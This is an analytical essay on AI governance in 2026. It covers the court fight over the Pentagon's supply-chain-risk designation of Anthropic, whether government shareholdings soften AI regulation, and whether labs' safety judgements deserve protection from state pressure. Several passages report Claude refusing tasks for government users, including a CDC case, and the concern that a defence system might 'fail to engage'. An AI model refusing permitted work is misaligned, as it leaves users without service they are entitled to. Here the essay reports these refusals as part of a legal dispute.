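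Lin read "adversary" and "sabotage" in section 3252 as referring to covert attacks, so a company that openly insisted on contract terms did not qualify. Hegseth also had not explained which less intrusive measures he had considered. The department's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

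Lin struck down the designation and permanently blocked the government from enforcing the two orders of February 27. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and found that five agencies had taken only interim steps against the company.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The D.C. Circuit hears challenges under section 4713 directly, without a trial court ruling first. On April 8 it refused to suspend the second designation while the case was pending. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military purchasing during an active conflict.

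On September 25 the court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, concluded that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude within the meaning of the law when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions", RedState reports, but held that the law covers what a supplier does to a product, whatever its reasons. Section 3252 requires an adversary and section 4713 does not, so he thought the California ruling was compatible with his own.

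Katsas found that the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He rejected the due process claim because officials had notified Anthropic promptly and let it contest the decision afterwards. He also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

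The wording of the two laws explains only part of the disagreement between the courts. Lin and Katsas judged the conduct of the same officials in the same week but reached opposite conclusions about whether the officials were punishing speech. They also described the technology differently. Lin treated the two limits as contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing on the department's systems. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could enforce them through training, and noted that Claude had refused tasks for government users before. Lin discussed one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but that agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

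Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to narrower threats. Every software company decides what its product will and won't do, so if "manipulate" covers all such choices, the main limit left on the power to designate is the secretary's own finding that the risk is serious.

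Anthropic asked the court on October 13 to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In California, there had been no further action after the permanent injunction (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

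### The effect on Anthropic and its competitors

Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract, but the threat to its other business was much larger. It estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would be ten times the contract's maximum value. Anthropic had reason to estimate high because it was suing the government, but the government offered no competing figure, according to the federal district court for the Northern District of California.

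Customers reacted before any judge had ruled. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, although that work was unrelated to the military. Trade associations told the court about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. According to early reports collected by Harris and Cho, some defence contractors had stopped using Claude and others were waiting to see how the conflict ended.

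Anthropic's annualized revenue nevertheless more than tripled between February and May, before the June export restriction. The government cited this growth as evidence that the designation had not damaged the company's reputation. Lin gave the argument little weight because her March injunction had blocked most of the measures. Anthropic's growth under a partly blocked ban doesn't establish how it would have fared under four months of the complete ban.

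The dispute also brought Anthropic publicity. On February 28, the day after Trump's order, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. Some people reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. The ranking reflects a burst of downloads, so it is weak evidence of how many people went on to pay.

OpenAI had announced its deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, told his staff that the deal's "safety layer" was "safety theater". By May 1 the Pentagon had also agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. Hegseth's January order required "any lawful use" in every AI contract, so these suppliers probably accepted that term. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists a brief filed by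 employees of OpenAI and Google in support of Anthropic.

Anthropic's refusal therefore kept Claude out of two uses, but it did not stop the Pentagon from seeking the same abilities elsewhere. Despite the dispute, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, according to news reports that Lin cited.

### A customer's choice and a wider punishment

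The government's measures went progressively further beyond its own military purchases.

| Measure | Who had to stop using Claude | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon changes supplier | The Pentagon | Not disputed |
| Section 4713 exclusion | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it | Upheld |
| Trump's order | All federal agencies | Blocked |
| Hegseth's order | Contractors in all their business | Blocked |

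Nobody in the case denied that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. A buyer can also have good reason to control what its contractors use, since a model inside a missile system matters to the military regardless of who installed it. The section 4713 exclusion is therefore partly an ordinary customer's choice, but it also carries an official finding that the supplier endangers national security, which may frighten customers who have no connection with the Pentagon.

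Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic can't be defended as a choice of supplier, and the government conceded in court that no statute authorised it. Justice Department lawyers had already said that contractors could use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But Hegseth never withdrew the order, and Lin pointed out that the department could have enforced it quietly by giving future contracts to companies that obeyed.

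### What a smaller company would face

Anthropic kept its two limits through nine months of conflict, but it had advantages that few suppliers have. It earned most of its money elsewhere, could pay for lawsuits in two courts, and had a new model that other agencies wanted. Fifteen groups, whose members included 149 former judges, filed briefs supporting it in the D.C. Circuit.

The section 4713 exclusion stayed in force throughout the case, and the 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products passed about three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. A small company that sold only to the Pentagon and its contractors might have gone out of business before getting a ruling.

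The case also can't show how often suppliers give in, because a company that quietly accepts the Pentagon's terms has no reason to sue. Such cases may become harder to find. Lyskawa (2026), in *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, reports that the September decision could make contractors more careful about publicising their disputes with the department.

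## Whether a government that owns shares regulates less strictly

Many people who object to public stakes in AI companies fear that the government would be lenient with a company it partly owned. Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told NOTUS that the government would be "a shareholder and a regulator at the same time". It might then hesitate to impose or enforce safety rules that reduced the value of its investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren has a similar concern, according to Quartz, and Axios noted that a stake in OpenAI would give the government a "vested interest" in whether to limit the release of the company's models.

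Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The government gains when the company's value rises.
2. Some safety measures lower that value.
3. The officials who decide on those measures respond to the loss.
4. Therefore the government regulates less strictly than it would if it owned nothing.

The government gains from a rising share price if its stake carries cash-flow rights, but a golden share like the one in U.S. Steel would not have this effect. Some safety measures clearly cost a company money. A delayed launch gives competitors time to catch up, and the filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 blocked some harmless requests from programmers. It is harder to establish that officials would regulate less strictly as a result, because the people who test models may not be the people who manage the government's shares.

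*The Shareholder's Brake*, a piece in the little-known newsletter scenarica, describes how a public fund's potential losses could influence officials without any corruption. In its example, a safety agency proposes to hold back a model for six months, and the fund's manager, as the job requires, tells the meeting how much the fund would lose. The agency may well win that argument. But over a hundred such decisions, according to the newsletter, the agency would increasingly have to prove that the danger outweighed the loss to a publicly owned fund.

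### The stake compared with the tax

In the newsletter's hypothetical example, the delay reduces OpenAI's value, then $852 billion, by 10%, or $85.2 billion. A 5% stake would lose $4.26 billion, about twice the newsletter's estimate.

But the government already has an interest in OpenAI's profits, because it taxes them. The federal tax rate on corporate profits is 21%, which leaves shareholders with 79%. If the company's value equals the present value of its future after-tax profits, an $85.2 billion loss for shareholders means a pre-tax loss of about $107.8 billion ($85.2 billion ÷ 0.79). The government would lose 21% of that in tax revenue, or about $22.6 billion.

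| Government's stake | Loss on shares | Loss of future tax | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $22.6 billion | $22.6 billion |
| 5% | $4.3 billion | $22.6 billion | $26.9 billion |
| 50% | $42.6 billion | $22.6 billion | $65.2 billion |

A 5% stake would therefore increase the government's financial loss from the delay by about 19%, while the 50% stake in Sanders's bill would nearly triple it. The government already regulates thousands of companies whose profits it taxes, so a financial interest alone doesn't stop it from imposing costly rules.

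The calculation assumes that:

- OpenAI eventually pays the full 21% on all its profits;
- the fall in value reflects lower expected profits, and not a change in investors' mood or in interest rates; and
- no other American company gains the business that OpenAI loses.

The first and last assumptions probably make the tax loss look too large. A company that has lost money for years can usually deduct those losses from later profits, so OpenAI might pay little tax for some time. If its customers switched to Google during the delay, the Treasury would collect tax from Google instead. If American competitors gained everything that OpenAI lost and paid tax on it at the same rate, the government would lose no tax, only the $4.26 billion on its shares. But the calculation also leaves out taxes on employees' wages and on investors' gains, which would give the government a larger interest in OpenAI's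 success before it owned any shares.

### What ownership adds

When a government owns shares in an AI developer, the financial cost of cautious regulation is easier to see. If officials delay a model, a listed company's share price can fall within minutes of the announcement, and reporters could calculate the loss to taxpayers the same day. Nobody publishes an estimate of the tax revenue that the Treasury loses from such a delay, which would have arrived over decades. The White House has promoted its Intel stake as a "direct windfall for American taxpayers", according to NOTUS. Officials who take credit for a gain may expect blame for a loss, even though neither changes the government's budget until it sells the shares.

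Ownership also ties the government's gains to particular companies. The Treasury can collect tax from whichever company wins a customer, but a fund that owns only OpenAI shares gains only if OpenAI wins. A fund with equal stakes in every lab would depend less on which one succeeded, but would still lose money if a new safety rule slowed them all.

Finally, a fund may have a manager with a duty to earn returns. That duty might give the manager a legal reason to object to safety measures that would reduce returns, whereas tax collectors don't normally attend meetings about safety to defend future revenue. The strength of the duty would depend on the law that created the fund. Scenarica expects the commission in Sanders's bill to judge itself by returns, but the bill directs the commission's representatives on company boards to pursue public safety even at the expense of profits. If the government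 instead put the shares in individual accounts, no manager would need to defend them. Millions of account holders might complain to Congress about a fall in value, but probably not if the dividends came to about $6 a year each.

### Publicly owned plants and utilities

The best statistics on how regulators treat public owners come from environmental law. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared publicly and privately owned facilities that did similar work under the same American laws. They examined 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. They used regression to adjust for differences such as facility size, water source, earlier violations and the incomes of people living nearby.

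| Outcome | Public compared with private facilities | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure to comply with the Clean Air Act | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority Clean Air Act violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Violations of drinking water health standards | 14% more | Yes |
| Violations of water testing and reporting rules | 29% more | Yes |
| Fine after a Clean Air Act violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
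| Any punitive measure after a Clean Air Act violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Formal enforcement after a drinking water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The evidence that public facilities break the rules more often is therefore stronger than the evidence that regulators punish them less. But the difference in compliance with the Clean Air Act was also no longer significant when Konisky and Teodoro included all types of facilities that report under the law, perhaps because the facilities varied so much. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warned against drawing simplistic conclusions from the study.

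Konisky and Teodoro argue that public agencies are harder to regulate, for reasons that have little to do with the regulator's income. Managers of a public hospital or utility often need political approval to raise the money for better equipment. Regulators can't credibly threaten to close a town's only water supplier, and a fine takes money from the public they are trying to protect. Public agencies can also appeal to politicians. After the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of legal and administrative disputes over environmental rules for its Tellico Dam, it got Congress to exempt the dam.

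Most of this doesn't apply to a lab in which the government owns 5%. The lab would still raise money from private investors and compete for customers, and a fine would still hurt mainly private owners. If the government fined the lab $100 million, the government's shares would lose about $5 million in value, but it would collect the $100 million. The study also can't show whether regulators are lenient with a company to protect their own government's investment, because local governments owned most of the public power plants and water utilities, while federal and state officials enforced the rules. The Tellico example is more relevant, because a lab with the government as a shareholder might find it easier to get help from Congress or the White House against its regulator.

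### Politically connected companies in China

In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), Fisman and Wang studied the safety records of publicly traded Chinese companies in mining, chemicals, metals and construction from 2008 to 2013. They called a company connected if one of its top executives had been a mayor or vice-mayor in the company's city, or an official of at least that rank in the provincial or central government. Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 workers, compared with 0.024 at other companies.

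Connected companies were larger and might have done more dangerous work. But when Fisman and Wang compared the same companies in years with and without a connected executive, they still found about 0.05 more deaths per 1,000 workers in the years with one. This makes it less likely that permanent differences between companies explain the result, though a company might hire a former official when its work is becoming more dangerous.

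Connections seemed to protect companies before an accident but not after one. Among companies that gained or lost a connected executive, news reports mentioned no major safety violations at connected companies in years without a death, compared with a rate of 4.6% at unconnected ones. A gap of that size could have arisen by chance. In years with a death, the rate was about 16% for both.

Fisman and Wang explain the pattern with a simple model. Inspecting a well-connected company has drawbacks for an official, who has to weigh them against the damage a fatal accident could do to their career. If that damage is small, the official may not inspect at all. Some Chinese provinces made accidents more damaging to officials' careers by tying promotion to keeping workplace deaths below a target. Death rates then fell, mostly at connected companies. Fines for pollution also fell at those companies,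 which may mean that they began using their influence to avoid environmental rules instead. The provinces did not adopt the policy at random, so Fisman and Wang treat these results as suggestive.

Fisman and Wang define a political connection by an executive's former job, not by a government shareholding, so their findings on connections don't directly measure the effect of public ownership. They also accounted for the share of each company that the state owned, and it did not consistently predict deaths. This is some evidence against the idea that state ownership by itself makes companies less safe, though they did not design the study to test that.

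A passive government stake in an AI lab would create few personal ties of the kind Fisman and Wang measured. A stake that let officials appoint directors would create more. Hiring former senior officials would also create more, and a lab can do that without any government stake. In either case, a regulator would have more reason to resist pressure from a fund manager if a serious accident would hurt the regulator's career.

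### Promotion and safety in one agency

Governments have often made one agency responsible for both promoting an industry and keeping it safe. In China, the Ministry of Coal Industry had to both increase output and maintain safety standards. The government moved responsibility for safety to a separate agency in 2001, but largely left enforcement to local boards, which may depend on officials whose careers benefit from economic growth.

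The US Atomic Energy Commission is the best-known American example. A 1954 law required it to continue making nuclear weapons, encourage private companies to use nuclear power, and protect the public from the dangers. According to a short history by its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency put its military and promotional duties first, which gradually damaged its credibility as a regulator. In another history, the NRC writes that more and more critics complained during the 1960s that the agency's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant location were too weak.

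By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) records that President Gerald Ford signed the law splitting the Atomic Energy Commission in October 1974 and that the two new agencies opened the following January. Supporters had their own reason to want the change, since people who distrust a regulator will also distrust the plants it approves. But the agreement doesn't prove that the old commission's rules were too weak, and the new regulator has some interest in describing its predecessor's faults.

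The Atomic Energy Commission had a conflict of interest because it was responsible for both regulating the nuclear power industry and helping it grow. That conflict did not depend on the government owning shares in power companies or making money from the industry. The US Commerce Department now has a similar combination of jobs in AI. It helps American companies sell chips and models abroad, decides which exports are too dangerous, and holds the government's shares in Intel. Even without the shares, its jobs of promoting and restricting exports could conflict.

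### Revenue and the Gulf oil spill

The Minerals Management Service, a US agency, is a closer comparison because its safety work could reduce the government's income. It leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected money from them, issued drilling permits and enforced safety rules. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and released more than four million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico.

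Bob Graham and William Reilly led the presidential commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. They testified that political demand for lease revenue and industry pressure had often pushed the offshore drilling regulator to put revenue and permits above safety (*Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly*, 2011). They also said the United States had the highest reported death rate per hour worked in offshore drilling among five comparable countries. Their commission's report said the regulator had a "built-in incentive" to promote drilling (quoted in *Blame to go around*, Safety+Health).

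Graham and Reilly mainly blamed management failures at BP, Halliburton and Transocean, the companies working on the well, and did not claim that this incentive caused the explosion. They also found that regulators lacked money and technical expertise, and that no rule set basic procedures for a crucial pressure test. A regulator with no interest in revenue might have missed the same problems if it had the same staff.

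Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, doubts that combining the jobs did much harm. The agency's revenue staff worked mainly in Colorado, while its leasing and safety staff worked near the Gulf. They cooperated so badly that Congress repeatedly criticised the agency for collecting too little money. A desire for revenue therefore seems unlikely to have corrupted the agency's safety inspectors.

Carrigan points instead to what politicians and voters wanted. The agency's staff testified at 22 congressional hearings that dealt substantially with offshore regulation between 1982 and 1995, but at only one between 1996 and 2009. In a 1990 Gallup poll, almost four times as many Americans prioritized the environment as prioritized economic growth. By early 2010, economic growth was ahead by 15 percentage points. A 1995 law waived royalties on many deep-water leases to encourage drilling, which suggests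 Congress wanted the oil for reasons other than royalties.

After the spill, the government split the agency into three. Carrigan argues that this changed little, since the new leasing and safety bureaus kept the same New Orleans office and computer system. According to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*, Graham and Reilly also thought the initial separation did not go far enough, because the divisions still reported to the same senior official.

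These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Graham and Reilly said that the demand for revenue reached the agency as political pressure, which can come from Congress or the White House even if a separate office handles the money. If the US government put its AI shares in the Treasury and its model testing in another department, the fund manager would be kept out of safety decisions, but both departments would still answer to the same president, who might still want a higher share price.

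The spill also weakens the scenarica newsletter's claim that ownership is safer in oil than in AI because an oil regulator and an oil shareholder both want a productive well. Graham and Reilly found that many of the decisions that made the Gulf well more dangerous had saved the companies time and money, so an oil regulator, like an AI regulator, sometimes has to delay something profitable.

### General Motors

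The US government's shareholding in General Motors after the 2009 rescue is an even closer parallel to a stake in an AI lab, because the government also regulated the safety of the company's products. The case has produced more suspicion than evidence of lenient regulation. In 2014 the company recalled 2.2 million vehicles because the ignition switch could turn itself off, which could affect the airbags, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Policy Issues in the General Motors Vehicle Recall* (2014). Roll Call's *Critics of GM Bailout Wonder Whether Government Ownership Hindered Response* (2014) reported that critics asked whether regulators had ignored the defect to protect the government's investment.

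The company built the cars in question before the rescue, when the government did not yet own it. Harry Wilson, who had advised the government on the rescue, said that its auto task force knew nothing about the switch and had struggled to get information from General Motors, according to Fleet Management Weekly's *Former U.S. Auto Adviser*. If Wilson is right, the task force lacked the information it would have needed to hide the defect, even though the government owned the company. But the task force was not the safety regulator, so Wilson's statement doesn't show what the regulator knew or why it didn't act sooner.

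### Favouring the company and rescuing it

A government may also favour a company it partly owns over that company's competitors. Suppose the government owns 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, and a federal decision moves $10 billion of value from Anthropic to OpenAI. The government's tax revenue would stay roughly the same, but its shares would gain $500 million. Unlike in the example of a delay, the stake creates a financial motive that taxation does not.

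The American Action Forum's *AI* lists several forms favouritism could take. Officials might give a part-owned company an advantage in bidding for government contracts, or the company's government-appointed directors might support rules that keep new competitors out. Customers might choose its products to please the White House. If the government owned part of every large lab, it would have less reason to prefer one of them, but it might profit if the labs competed less.

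Scenarica adds that a large lab can afford to give away 5% of its shares in return for goodwill, while a start-up with a safer design may have nothing the government wants. This could affect safety as well as competition if officials wrote rules that suited the methods of companies in which the government held shares. But large labs can gain political influence in other ways, and all the leading labs had access to the White House in 2026 without giving the government any shares.

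In February 2010, while the government owned shares in General Motors, Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood told owners of certain Toyotas to stop driving them. *The General Motors Scandal May Be Worse Than You Think*, an opinion column in Reason, suggests that the administration was harder on Toyota than on the company it partly owned. To support this suspicion, someone would need to show that officials treated similar evidence about the two companies differently, and preferably that the difference appeared only after the government bought its shares.

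The other fear is a bailout. In November 2025, Warren asked the White House for assurances that the government would not rescue OpenAI or its competitors. Adam Thierer, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration's proposed stake in OpenAI*, also expects that labs with government shareholders might ask taxpayers for help if AI proved to be a financial bubble. The possibility of a rescue could affect safety long before a crisis, because lenders who expected a rescue would charge a lab less interest, and the lab could use the money it saved to take greater risks.

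A small stake would be a poor financial reason for a rescue. If the government spent $100 billion to save $200 billion of a company's value, a 5% stake would account for only $10 billion of the value saved. The government would more likely act to protect jobs, the financial system or military supplies. In the car industry, the rescue came before the ownership. *A Retrospective Look at Rescuing and Restructuring General Motors and Chrysler* (Goolsbee and Krueger, 2015) describes how the two companies came to ask for a bailout, and the government obtained its shares through the rescue that followed. A stake could still make a rescue somewhat more likely, because officials who had promised the public a dividend from AI would be embarrassed if the shares became worthless.

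### Why a part-owner might still be strict

Supporters of public stakes can challenge the premise that safety measures lower a company's value, because accidents lower it too. In the Chinese study, connected companies' share prices fell about 8% more than those of unconnected companies in the 30 trading days after a fatal accident. The Gulf spill caused tens of billions of dollars in economic losses, and BP's shareholders would have been better off with a slower and safer well. A public fund that planned to hold its shares for decades might therefore welcome a short delay that prevented a disaster.

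This is a good objection to the claim that owners dislike all safety rules, but the argument holds even if they dislike only some. A company can't lose more than it is worth, while an accident with a powerful AI model could do much more damage than that to other people. Many victims might also be unable to prove which model caused the harm. In these cases, a safety measure can be good for the public but bad for shareholders.

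Unlike a private shareholder, a government has a reason to care about those other people. Suppose a model might cause an accident that would wipe out the $852 billion company and do another $1 trillion of harm to the public, and that the delay in the earlier example would prevent it. A fund manager who considered only the shares would support the delay if the chance of the accident was above 10%, since the delay would cost 10% of the company's value and the accident would cost all of it. A government with no shares that considered its tax revenue and the harm to the public would support the delay if the chance was above about 1.8%. Owning 5% of the company would raise the government's threshold to 2.1%, and owning half would raise it to 3.9%.

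The $1 trillion harm is an invented figure, but the comparison suggests that who makes the decision can matter more than the size of the stake. A government with a 5% stake would act almost as it would without one if it considered everyone's losses, but it would be much less cautious if it adopted the fund manager's view. The government also can't measure these probabilities precisely. Officials would see the share price fall, but nobody would see the accident that the delay had prevented, so the visible loss might get too much attention. The government also might not give the same weight to harm in other countries.

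Sanders would go further and use the government's votes and board seats to make companies safer. A passive stake would give the government the financial interest that worries Purser without those powers, but it would also give officials less control to abuse.

Politics may matter more than these financial incentives. The Trump administration restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 when it owned no part of either company. An administration that feared falling behind China could also approve a dangerous model without owning shares. A loss of $4.26 billion is small compared with the importance American officials already attach to AI. The Gulf case also suggests that a change in public opinion can weaken enforcement for years.

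Yet a government's financial interests and political aims can also favour the same decision. Four months after the government arranged to take a share of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales in China, it agreed to allow sales of a more powerful chip for a larger share. This fits the argument that owning shares leads a government to regulate less strictly, since the government stood to gain from the sales. But officials may also have had commercial or diplomatic reasons to relax the controls, and there is no record of what they would have decided if the Treasury had received nothing.

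## Whether a lab's safety judgement should be protected from the state

Official pressure could make AI less safe even if the government owned no shares and enforced its rules strictly, because a lab might give up a sound safety judgement to avoid a penalty. The argument for protecting labs has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Labs sometimes reach safety judgements that officials would not reach.
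2. Official pressure changes some of those judgements for reasons other than safety.
3. The changed decisions are worse, or at least more mistakes get through because the lab no longer judges for itself.
4. Therefore the state should not be able to impose a heavy cost on a lab for its safety judgements.

The third premise doesn't require labs to be wiser than officials. Suppose a lab and a government each fail to recognise 20 of every 100 dangerous models, and their mistakes are unrelated. If either can stop a release, only four of the 100 reach the public. If the lab follows the government, 20 do. However, a second judge also blocks more harmless models. If each wrongly objects to 10% of them, the public loses 19% instead of 10%. The benefit shrinks if the lab and the government rely on the same tests, because they will then tend to miss the same dangers.

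These figures hold only if one objection is enough to stop a model. If both the lab and the government must object, 36 of the 100 dangerous models get through, which is more than with one judge. This version of the argument therefore supports letting a lab withhold a model, but not letting it release one that officials consider dangerous.

### Anticipatory compliance

Anticipatory compliance is when a lab changes its plans to suit officials before they ask, because it expects them to punish a refusal.

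Suppose a lab's executives want to forbid a certain military use of their model. They guess there is a 20% chance the ban will provoke the government into measures that cost the company $2 billion. The expected cost is $400 million, so they may leave the ban out of the contract. No official has threatened them, and perhaps none knew they were considering a ban. Since February 2026, every lab has been able to base such a guess on what happened to Anthropic. The court rulings against some of the government's measures should lower the estimated chance, but not to zero.

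This behaviour is hard to observe because it produces no order, refusal or lawsuit. The executives may never write down that they were afraid, and they may have had other reasons for the decision, as OpenAI may have had when it delayed GPT-5.6.

The best evidence so far concerns what executives expect. The Cairo Review relays reports that several AI executives believe labs must give officials early access to advanced models and consult them continuously around major launches, although the June executive order made participation voluntary. This suggests labs feel pressure, but doesn't show that any lab changed a safety judgement. Early access might improve those judgements if government testers find faults that the lab missed.

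It is hard to tell whether fear of the government or ordinary commercial interest is moving the Pentagon's other suppliers towards military work. They could see how refusing had hurt Anthropic, but labs were already moving in that direction, and military contracts pay well. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes companies that once broadly prohibited military work and now seek it. To separate the two motives, a researcher would need internal documents, like those that emerged from the lawsuit over Intel. Without them, the researcher could check whether the labs that depended most on government loosened their terms fastest after February.

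### Investors and competitors

Labs and officials clearly disagree about risk at times. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their most advanced models were dangerous and called for independent testing before release, while Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). It is harder to tell whether a lab's decisions reflect its view of the risk or its commercial position.

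In the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections. Keeping that promise could have been very expensive, because the company might have had to pause while its competitors continued. Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment in February 2026, as Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains. In the same month, however, it withstood government pressure and refused the Pentagon's terms at the risk of losing billions of dollars.

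One safety argument for the change is that if the most careful lab stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead and set the standards for everyone else. Anthropic made a similar point after the September accord, saying "you can't do safety from second place", according to a critic's list reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* by the newsletter writer thezvi. The argument may be correct, but a lab that follows it will be only somewhat more careful than its most reckless serious competitor.

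On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised a public statement against the company. "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", the signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* wrote, accusing it of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, people who want AI development to slow down and others who want it to go as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, summarises the centre's three charges:

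- Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself, but presents this ability to investors as a core advantage.
- It weakened its scaling policy by dropping the commitment to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Anthropic's own documents support part of the first charge. Its filing for the share sale described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned that month and said the two companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety.

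Exame points out that the statement is not a technical test of Anthropic's models. Some of the signatories run technology companies, and the signatories disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. But the change to the scaling policy is publicly documented, and it matters here because supporters of lab independence often rely on Anthropic as their best example.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment for *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). It had answered similar criticism earlier. After Coxon resigned, a spokesperson said that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. In October Amodei replied at length to a critic, Nathan Calvin, listing decisions that had cost the company something, including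 delaying Mythos, filtering biological material aggressively, refusing to sell to companies based in China and opposing the Pentagon. Amodei acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each one. thezvi accepts that the decisions were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced the six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained AI to research future models, which bears directly on the charge about self-improving AI. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay and called it a significant concession. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's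 shares still rose 15.9% that day, so investors evidently didn't panic, though share prices move for many reasons.

Commercial pressure can favour caution while customers and investors reward it, but more often a lab earns money by releasing models and loses money by withholding them. A refusal that costs a lab a lot of money is therefore better evidence of real concern about safety than one that saves it money. Even costly refusals can bring in customers, as when Claude topped Apple's app chart after Anthropic's break with the Pentagon.

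The first premise still holds, because it requires only that labs sometimes notice or act on a danger that officials would ignore. But protecting a lab from the state does not protect it from its investors. Some labs have created trusts and special boards to protect them from investors.

### Whether pressure has changed decisions for the wrong reasons

There is little public evidence for the second premise. In the Pentagon dispute, the courts disagreed about whether officials had punished Anthropic for its speech, but the company kept its two limits. In June, official pressure changed what Anthropic and OpenAI released, but officials gave security reasons both times. Neither episode clearly shows a lab changing a safety judgement because officials wanted something unrelated to safety.

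Such cases may exist. Officials can cite security for a decision they made for other reasons, and the government's revenue shares from chip exports show that it will trade security permissions for money. If labs complied before officials asked them to, there would also be little evidence of it. But a lack of evidence for hidden pressure isn't evidence that it is common. The second premise is plausible, but it is still mostly a prediction about what officials with this much leverage will do.

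### The case for public control

The third premise looks weakest where officials are more cautious than the lab. In June, officials held back models that Anthropic considered ready for release. If they had been right about the danger, protecting Anthropic's judgement would have exposed the public to it. They may also have intelligence about attackers that a company lacks.

Supporters of public control also argue that, because a powerful model can endanger everyone, decisions about its risks should be made by people whom voters can remove. Voters can remove those who govern them but not a lab's chief executive. On this view, elected institutions should decide when machines may kill in war, even if a company would decide more wisely. Mistral, a French AI company, told Axios that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" is itself a risk. Mistral had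 a commercial reason to say so, since it publishes its models for others to modify, but many people who don't sell models share the concern.

This democratic argument gives an elected government a good claim to decide which weapons its army uses. It doesn't follow that a particular company must supply them, any more than a legal right to hold executions obliges a particular drug company to sell the drugs. The demand for "any lawful use" also came from the defense secretary rather than a vote in Congress, so a lab that refuses it hasn't overruled the legislature.

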